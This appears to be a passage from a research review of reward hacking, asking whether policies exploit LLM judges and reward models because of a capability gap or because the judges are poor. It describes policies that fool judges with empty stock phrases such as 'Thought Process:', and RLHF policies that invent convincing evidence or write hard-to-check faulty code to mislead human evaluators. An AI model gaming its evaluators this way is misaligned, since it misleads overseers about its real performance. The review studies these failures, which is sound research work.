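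The comparison between the policy and the judge that trained it is less clear. That judge had half as many parameters as the policy and may have been less skilled. A defender of the gap account could therefore say that the policy out-classed a weak judge, and that the stronger models happened to share that judge's weakness.

The result also depended on the starting model. Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not score as high on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suggest only that differences between the starting models were responsible. Llama may have produced parts of the exploit more often before training, which would fit the sampling claim, but Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

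### A 7B policy that fooled the 72B judge training it

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence against the gap account because it involves no intermediate judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained a policy from Qwen2.5-7B, using the 72-billion-parameter model of the same family as the judge. The judge had about ten times as many parameters as the policy, and it only had to decide whether the policy's final answer matched the reference answer it was given for each question.

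The policy stopped answering the questions. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL distance rose sharply despite a KL penalty. When Zhao and colleagues tested the trained policy on 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were only the words "Thought Process:". Nearly all the rest were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

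This run is good evidence that a policy does not have to out-class its judge in size or information to exploit it. The exploit required no skill at the task. It was also easy to find, because models often begin their answers with phrases like these, and the policy only had to stop there. The run used 120,000 answers, four to each of 30,000 questions. Zhao and colleagues also show a run that did not collapse, so the outcome was not inevitable.

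### How often judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether other judges had the same weakness. They submitted ten nearly empty answers to every question in five test sets, three in mathematics and two covering a wider range of subjects. Four of the answers were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were opening phrases such as "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The judges all had the reference answer, and every submission they accepted was a false positive.

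The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for a single answer on a single test set. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-annotated benchmark of ordinary answers.

| Judge | Average false positives | Highest false positives | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
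| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it handles empty ones. Llama 3 70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B on VerifyBench but accepted empty answers more than six times as often. Results also varied widely between test sets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as correct on 58% of questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, but on none from one of the general sets.

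Models built specifically to check answers did better on average but could still be fooled. General-Verifier had an average acceptance rate of 9.7% for these answers, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhao and colleagues also trained judges that rejected nearly all of these answers. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may have different rates.

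These tests used fixed answers, so they do not show how often a policy would learn to exploit each judge.

### Larger judges were not steadily safer

Zhao and colleagues tested seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which allows a cleaner comparison of sizes. The false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. But the smallest model was a poor judge overall. Its agreement with human graders was only 0.10 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), compared with 0.80 or more for the others.

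Zhao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for each part of this pattern. The smallest model may reject anything that looks different from the reference answer. Models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters may detect loose similarities but be unable to check them, while those with 7 or 14 billion can compare answers properly. The largest models may solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the answer they were supposed to grade. Zhao and colleagues sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this.

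They tested the last idea by removing the question from the prompt, which left the judge with only the answer and the reference. The 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The idea therefore seems better supported for mathematics than for other subjects. Even for mathematics, the test isn't conclusive, because removing the question also reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's errors.

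If the explanation is right, the largest judges make this mistake partly because they are good at the task. According to the gap account, extra skill should make a judge harder to exploit, but here it may have made the judges easier to exploit. The result covers only one family of models and one kind of error, but it shows that a larger judge is not necessarily safer against a given exploit.

Letting the judges reason before they answered did not reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues had each judge write out its reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. The 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, although its rate on grade-school maths rose to 95.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

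### Answers that mislead people

People are also stronger than small language models at many tasks, and before the work on judges, researchers had looked at whether policies that learn to fool automatic evaluators also fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter policies, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The reward during training came from automatic proxies, not from people scoring the answers. For the questions, the proxy was one of two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about arguments for this kind of question and the other on general preferences from users of a chatbot website. For the programs, it was the two easiest tests for each problem.

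Wen and colleagues then had people grade answers from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators graded answers about passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students graded programs, had ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the policy had produced an answer, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of proxy reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
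|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialized reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the policies were trained, evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. On the passages, the policies learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Many of the faulty programs passed all the tests that evaluators wrote for them. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

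The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need much longer than the three minutes allowed to read. Each question had two possible answers, so the evaluators were only slightly better than chance even before training. The result therefore does not show that a 7-billion-parameter model out-reasoned educated adults. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' ability, and the effect of giving them more time is also unknown.

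### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the set-up produced much of this effect. The code cut the passages given to the policy to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna et al. used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and found that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The policy therefore usually lacked the information needed to find the right answer, and the reward model could only reward arguments for sounding good.

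Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model. The proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, replaced the Llama 2 policy with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

They attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they cut the passages again but kept the new model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the hacking did not return. The full passages explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the hacking may have stopped because of the new model or the reasoning step. They did not have the computing budget to test those two changes separately.

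*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long documents. The second point reasonably describes some human oversight, but it doesn't justify cutting the policy's own copy of the passage. The results on passages are therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

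The human study's results are still relevant to whether a policy must out-class its judge to exploit it. The policy had seen only a fraction of the passage, so it could not have understood the text better than a careful reader, yet its arguments persuaded people more often after training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its finding that evaluators made errors at a higher rate still stands.

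Their criticism of the programming experiment is milder. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit, and a tight output limit may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to check. But they did not retrain the programming policy, and they write in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

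## Reward model size against policy size

Most of the language-model experiments so far paired a policy with one judge, or changed only the judge. They show that a weaker policy can fool a stronger judge, but not how much the size of each model matters. Gao and colleagues varied both sizes, in an experiment that later work on overoptimization usually builds on.

### How gold reward rises and falls

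Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 of them for training. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policies were versions of GPT-3 with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, first trained to follow instructions by imitating human demonstrations.

One of the paper's examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote the answers and a 12-million-parameter proxy scored them. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was the correct one, "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, it was a remark about potholes, which the gold model also misjudged, scoring it at 0.55, slightly above the correct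 answer.

Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL distance and R for the gain in gold reward since the start. Their formulas are

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the reward model scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

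They found the formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best, not by deriving them from theory. However, the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

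The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/2β, or a KL distance of α²/4β². The gold reward there is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the height of the peak.) The table shows these values for two invented reward models, both with α = 1.

| β | d at the peak | KL distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL distance at which the whole gain is lost |
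|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 100 |

Halving β doubles the largest possible gain and quadruples the KL distance at which it occurs. Both curves still turn down, as they do for any β above zero. A developer who optimized against the worse reward model up to the KL distance where the better one peaks would end up with no net gain.

A developer using best-of-n might never see the better curve fall, because reaching 6.25 nats takes about 1,400 answers per question and reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning covers the same KL distance with far less computation, so it can go past the peak even with a good reward model. Its curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves that peak from about 7.4 nats to about 20, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow a lot more training.

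### Larger reward models allowed more optimization

Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained every reward model on the same 90,000 comparisons to isolate the effect of reward model size. Both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size and β fell as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore had higher peaks, at greater KL distances.

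*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the trends for reward model size and amount of data with openly available models and a different gold reward model. For its best-of-n experiments, the team had to corrupt 25% of the training labels, because overoptimization was hard to see with clean labels at the values of n they could feasibly run.

Like other experiments that change only the evaluator, these fit both the gap account and the judge account.

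### A larger policy did not overoptimize more

Gao and colleagues next compared the 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which Gao and colleagues treat as a measure of how far the policy exploits the reward model, was also almost the same for both.

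They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. If anything, it was slower per training step, because it moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps.

The two policies were 100 and 500 times the size of that reward model, so the gap may already have been too wide for a further increase to matter. Gao and colleagues also ran the comparison against a 3-billion-parameter reward model and observed similar results. The smaller policy had fewer than half as many parameters as this reward model, and the larger one had twice as many. Making the policy larger than its reward model therefore made no obvious difference, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the gap account.

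One hypothesis is that training only reweights the answers a policy already tends to give. If so, a larger policy starts out imitating human answers better but does not put more pressure on the reward model.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and acknowledge that they could have missed a trend. They also think that none of their models was capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and they warn that their formulas may break down for models that are. Liu and colleagues' policy used invented platform rules against its judge. This looks closer to active manipulation than the tornado answer does, although nothing shows that the policy planned it.

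Wang gives another reason for doubt. He writes that Gao and colleagues noted a conflict between their policy-size result and other internal findings, but this seems to be a misreading. The paper reports that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that larger reward models did not need much less data than smaller ones to do better. Its footnote about contradictory internal findings concerns this comparison between larger and smaller reward models.

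### Later comparisons of policy sizes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares three policy sizes. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a judge decided which criteria the answer met. Three stronger reference judges from different companies checked the results. The researchers measured the weighted share of the criteria a policy had started to get credit for that all three reference judges rejected.

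One study trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For all three policies, the share of new credit that was undeserved began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The largest policy therefore exploited the judge about as much as the smallest.

Changing the judge made a large difference. When gpt-oss-120b graded the 7-billion-parameter policy on the same medical questions, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not trend upwards. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria, compared with 4.8% for gpt-oss-120b, and the gap was larger on science questions. Over the training runs in both subjects, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as gpt-oss-120b. Judges that differ moderately on ordinary answers can therefore differ a lot once a policy has trained against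 them.

The stronger judge made fewer mistakes than the weaker one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The most common was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The policy trained with the stronger judge also did better on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. It improved until the end of training, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

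Even with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, strong judges that graded without the rubric still preferred the model's answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness, and a larger evaluator can't correct for qualities it isn't instructed to check.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger policies hacked their reward less, which is the opposite of what the gap account predicts. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% in the most favourable setting. Hacking may have declined with size because a more capable policy can earn more of its reward from good answers.

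### Where larger policies peaked sooner

The best evidence for an effect of policy size comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion.

They trained their gold model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained the smaller judges on further pairs of human-written stories that the gold model had labelled. As in Liu and colleagues' work, only some of the judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

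The policies were trained with online direct preference optimization (online DPO). A policy wrote two stories for the same prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more probable relative to the other. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and training skipped pairs on which its verdicts cancelled out. Every 10 steps, the gold model compared the policy's stories with others, and Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings.

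For a policy with 4 billion parameters, larger non-reasoning judges kept helping even once they were larger than the policy. The policy's gold rating peaked at 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion one and 1719 with a 14-billion one. By the Elo formula, the best policy trained with the 14-billion judge would beat the best one trained with the 4-billion judge in about 79% of the gold model's comparisons. Larger reasoning judges also helped, but less consistently. The policy's rating peaked at 1507 with the 8-billion reasoning judge and 1451 with the 14-billion one.

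The gains should have stopped at 4 billion parameters if the evaluator only needed to be at least as large as the policy. But Raychev and colleagues warn that parameter counts do not show whether judging stories is harder than writing them.

They then fixed the judge at 4 billion parameters and varied the policy. With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating near step 130 and the 4-billion one near step 320. The two smallest policies peaked at around step 460, near the end of the run. The 4-billion-parameter policy was clearly overoptimized between steps 320 and 460, when its rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These two ratings are on different scales, and neither scale matches the ones above. Judged by the gold model, the final policy would beat the one from step 320 only about 15% of the time.

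The gap account predicts this pattern, and the experiment changes only the policy, but the evidence has some weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues measured training in steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL distance. A larger policy may have changed more per step. The KL records from the story experiments cannot show whether it did, because nobody can fully reconstruct how they were processed. Each curve also comes from a single run.

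The 8-billion-parameter policy also had the highest peak of the four, so by step 130 it was writing better stories, according to the gold model, than the smaller policies ever did. Perhaps it learned everything useful it could from the judge sooner, without being better at finding the judge's errors. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses earlier, but do not claim to have identified the cause.

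Policy size had a different effect with the non-reasoning judge of the same size. Larger policies reached higher gold ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450. A policy twice as large as its judge therefore does not always peak early, so the timing of the peak must also depend on something about the judge.

Swapping the sizes of policy and judge gives another comparison. The table shows the average of each run's five highest gold ratings.

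| Policy size | Judge size | Non-reasoning judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

With reasoning judges, a policy half the size of its judge did better than one twice the size, but with non-reasoning judges the larger policy did better. A larger policy probably writes better stories to begin with, so the table mixes that benefit with any harm from a wider gap between policy and judge. The harm may have outweighed the benefit with reasoning judges.

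Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 of their matched configurations. With non-reasoning judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with about 176 more Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with about 136. With reasoning judges, the figures were 119 and 116. According to Wang, an earlier version of this work found that reward model size mattered most, but these fits do not support that ranking. The fits are rough because the formula has six constants for 16 data points.

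### Test accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's value in training

The story experiments suggest that a developer cannot choose an evaluator by its accuracy on a test set, although one would expect this to work if larger evaluators help because they make fewer errors. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than non-reasoning judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold rating. Across all eight, the difference averaged 126 Elo points. The 95% interval excluded zero in five of them, but these intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

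A more accurate version of the same judge can also train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each saved version. The version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the final version did.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies, and the correlation's strength depended on how accuracy was measured.

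Gao and colleagues had conjectured a simpler rule, that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data. They found only weak evidence for this. Their reward models differed in size and data but shared an architecture and training method, so the evidence might not extend to judges built differently.

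Accuracy could mislead because the test set contained human-written stories, while training used pairs that the policy had just written.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do, as Raychev and colleagues show for DPO. For a given pair of stories, let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the policy's log-probabilities towards the better story and away from the worse one. Reversing the label on that pair changes the gradient of the loss by

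b∇Δ,

where b is a constant and ∇Δ is the direction in which the policy's weights would have to move to increase Δ fastest. A wrong label therefore does more damage on some pairs than on others, and wrong labels that push in the same direction can add up. Two judges that are both right 80% of the time can train very different policies. Raychev and colleagues did not have the records to test whether this explains their results.

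Another possible explanation is that the gold model was biased. It was a non-reasoning Qwen3 model, so it may have shared preferences with the non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues used a reasoning model as their gold judge, and their reasoning judges did better. In both experiments, the gold model gave its highest ratings to policies trained with judges of its own type, so some of each result may reflect this similarity rather than better judging.

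The stories give some reason for suspicion. When the policy and the non-reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The gold model rated these stories highly, but few readers would want nearly every story to open the same way.

Raychev and colleagues ran a small check in which a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared the best policies from the two kinds of training on 80 prompts. It chose the one trained with a non-reasoning judge 42 times, or 52.5% (95% interval about 42% to 63%). Policies trained with a non-reasoning judge won 17 of 40 comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with the 14-billion ones. The checking judge was another non-reasoning Qwen3 model, and no people rated the stories.

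The check does not settle whether non-reasoning judges train better writers. But the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, so even a tie would mean that their extra accuracy produced no visible improvement in the policy.

### What more preference data buys

Developers can also try to improve an evaluator by training it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that training a 12-million-parameter reward model on more data led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold reward, but a single pass through four times as much data helped substantially.

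Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far this can go. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards, and a *KL budget* K, the largest KL distance that the policy may move. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

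s √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

so it grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the amount of data.

Both limits come from a bound on the best of N independent draws from a normal distribution. For any t > 0, the expected value of the best draw is at most ln(N)/t + ts²/2 above the average. Minimizing this over t gives s√(2 ln N). A policy that moves K nats can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers, so it gains at most s√(2K).

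The limit on data comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer has learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even perfect use of the data could only find the best answer in it. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets that come within a constant factor of this limit, so it cannot be made much tighter in their model.

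More data raises this ceiling slowly. When p = 1, the largest possible gain is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the 3.8 ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons.

The bound also suggests a KL budget of roughly ln(pM), so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one cannot raise the ceiling and, with an ordinary reward model, risks overoptimization. In the theory, gold reward would level off instead of falling if the proxy drew all the right conclusions from the comparisons. The fall thus comes from a reward model that gives high scores its data does not justify.

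Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and its difference from √(ln M) was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies trained on clean labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. The trend held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

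The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones. It also trained no policies, and only chose among or reweighted answers that one fixed model had already written. Reinforcement learning could move a policy towards answers that this model would almost never produce.

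The bound contains no term for the capability gap. The policy's skill could enter indirectly, because a better policy may write answers of more even quality and so have a smaller s. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that their larger policy had less to gain. The bound also has no term for the evaluator's size, because it holds for any way of using the comparisons. But in practice, larger reward models did better with the same 90,000 comparisons, so small ones seem to miss some of the information in their data.

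The theory assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. Developers can instead collect new ones as the policy changes, and retrain the reward model on the answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward rises by

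βd ln k.

With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5, more than the whole gain of about 1.8 from a single round with α = 1. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail when rounds become too short.

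## An experiment that separates judge quality from the capability gap

Weakening a judge causes it to make more mistakes and also lowers its skill relative to the policy's. The faster hacking that Kenton and colleagues saw when they weakened their judge therefore fits both explanations, judge quality and the capability gap. Testing more judges with the same policy doesn't separate the two explanations, because the best judge is always also the most skilled relative to that policy.

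A crossed design varies both the judge and the policy. Suppose one pair combines a mediocre judge with a very weak policy, and another combines a good judge with a much stronger policy. The mediocre judge can then have the larger capability lead over its policy. The gap account predicts that it will resist exploitation at least as long as the good judge, while the judge account predicts that it will be exploited first. Wang built his study of maths judges around comparisons like this.

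### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (0.5B and 1.5B). Wang first fine-tuned them on 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. The 0.5B model then solved 33% of 200 held-out problems, and the 1.5B model solved 61%.

Three Qwen2.5 judges (1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters) and a 3B Llama judge graded both policies. An 8B Llama model and two OLMo-2 models (1B and 7B) graded only the 0.5B policy. A 0.6B Qwen3 model, the only judge smaller than its policy, graded only the 1.5B policy. Wang trained each of these 12 policy-judge pairs two to four times with different random seeds, for 42 runs in total.

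Each judge answered Yes or No when asked whether a solution's final answer was correct, without an answer key or any written reasoning. The reward was the judge's confidence in Yes over No, rescaled to between 0 and 1. There was no KL penalty.

Training raised acceptance in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it, but no pair's average accuracy ever rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting level. With the weakest judges, accuracy collapsed. The 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with the 1.5B Qwen judge and to 2% with the 1B OLMo judge.

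To check whether the training recipe could improve accuracy, Wang also rewarded both policies using the answer key. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from no gain. Only the 1.5B policy's lack of progress can therefore be attributed to the judges. The experiment measures how quickly a policy exploits errors that its judge made from the start. It doesn't reproduce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues studied, because accuracy never clearly rose under the judges.

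Most of these errors were ordinary. An AI agent classified 220 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and the judges had accepted. The first mistake was a wrong plan in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. None relied on a stray symbol or stock phrase like those that fooled the judges in Zhao and colleagues' study.

### How Wang measured judges and hacking

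Wang measured a judge's quality by its *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. He measured it before training, on the policy's own answers, so the same judge has a different AUC for each policy.

Judges also differ in how readily they accept answers. To put them on a common footing, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pair at the score that let through 80% of right answers before training. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers above this threshold before training, and F is the share at some later step, the *fooled fraction* is

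(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

The fooled fraction is 0 when the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 when it accepts all of them. For example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers before training and about 86% late in training, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.595/0.735, or 0.81.

The *onset* is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.5 in two consecutive five-step windows. It measures how fast the policy exploits the judge. The *plateau* is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and measures how far the exploitation goes.

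For the capability gap, Wang used

logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The 3B Qwen judge was worse than the 7B Qwen judge but further ahead of its policy. The gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus the logit of the policy's accuracy. The 3B judge had an AUC of 0.844 (logit 1.69) on the answers of the 0.5B policy, whose accuracy was 0.33 (logit −0.71), so the gap was 2.40. The 7B judge had an AUC of 0.873 (logit 1.93) on the answers of the 1.5B policy, whose accuracy was 0.61 (logit 0.45), so the gap was 1.49 when computed from unrounded logits.

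This measure subtracts skill at solving problems from skill at judging answers. The two have different baselines, since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on judging but solves almost no problems. So a gap of zero wouldn't mean that a judge and policy were equally capable, though the measure can still rank pairs.

### The judge with the larger lead gave way first

Wang chose two comparisons before running them. In both, the pair with the larger gap has the worse judge.

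| Policy and Qwen2.5 judge | Gap | Onset (steps) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| | | | |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The 0.5B policy fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge (97.5% interval 2.4 to 5.1), and did so on far more of its wrong answers. In the other comparison, the policy in the pair with the larger gap fooled its judge 1.9 times sooner (interval 1.2 to 3.0). Both results contradict the gap account.

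The ratio of 3.5 depends somewhat on the threshold. With the 7B judge, the fooled fraction levelled off just below 0.5, so small fluctuations determined when a run crossed the threshold, and one of the four runs with the 1.5B policy never did. With a threshold of 0.3, which all these runs passed, the ratio falls to 2.6. The ratio is 2.3 when measured by KL distance instead of steps, but Wang had the necessary records for only two of the four runs with the 7B judge.

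An intermediate pair, the 0.5B policy with the 7B judge, helps to show where the gap account fails. Replacing the 3B judge with the 7B one raised the gap from 2.40 to about 2.75 and delayed onset at the 0.3 threshold from 17 steps to 49, a delay that both accounts predict. Replacing the 0.5B policy with the 1.5B one then cut the gap to 1.49, well below the original 2.40. If the gap determined onset, it should have come before step 17, but it came at step 45.

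### Changing only the policy

Four judges graded both policies, which gives four cases where only the policy changed. The table uses the 0.3 threshold.

| Judge | Onset, 0.5B policy | Onset, 1.5B policy | Plateau, 0.5B policy | Plateau, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3B | 17 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 49 | 45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3B | 19 | 34 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

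According to the gap account, the stronger policy should fool each judge sooner and to a greater extent. It did neither with three of the four judges. The 7B judge is the exception, but both differences there are small.

One result favours the gap account. At the original threshold of 0.5, the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge about twice as fast as the 0.5B policy did, which counted as an effect of policy size under the decision rule Wang had written in advance. He doesn't accept this conclusion, because three of the four runs with the 0.5B policy never crossed 0.5, and the difference almost disappears at a threshold of 0.3 or when measured in KL distance. His reasons are good, but he set the rule aside after seeing the result.

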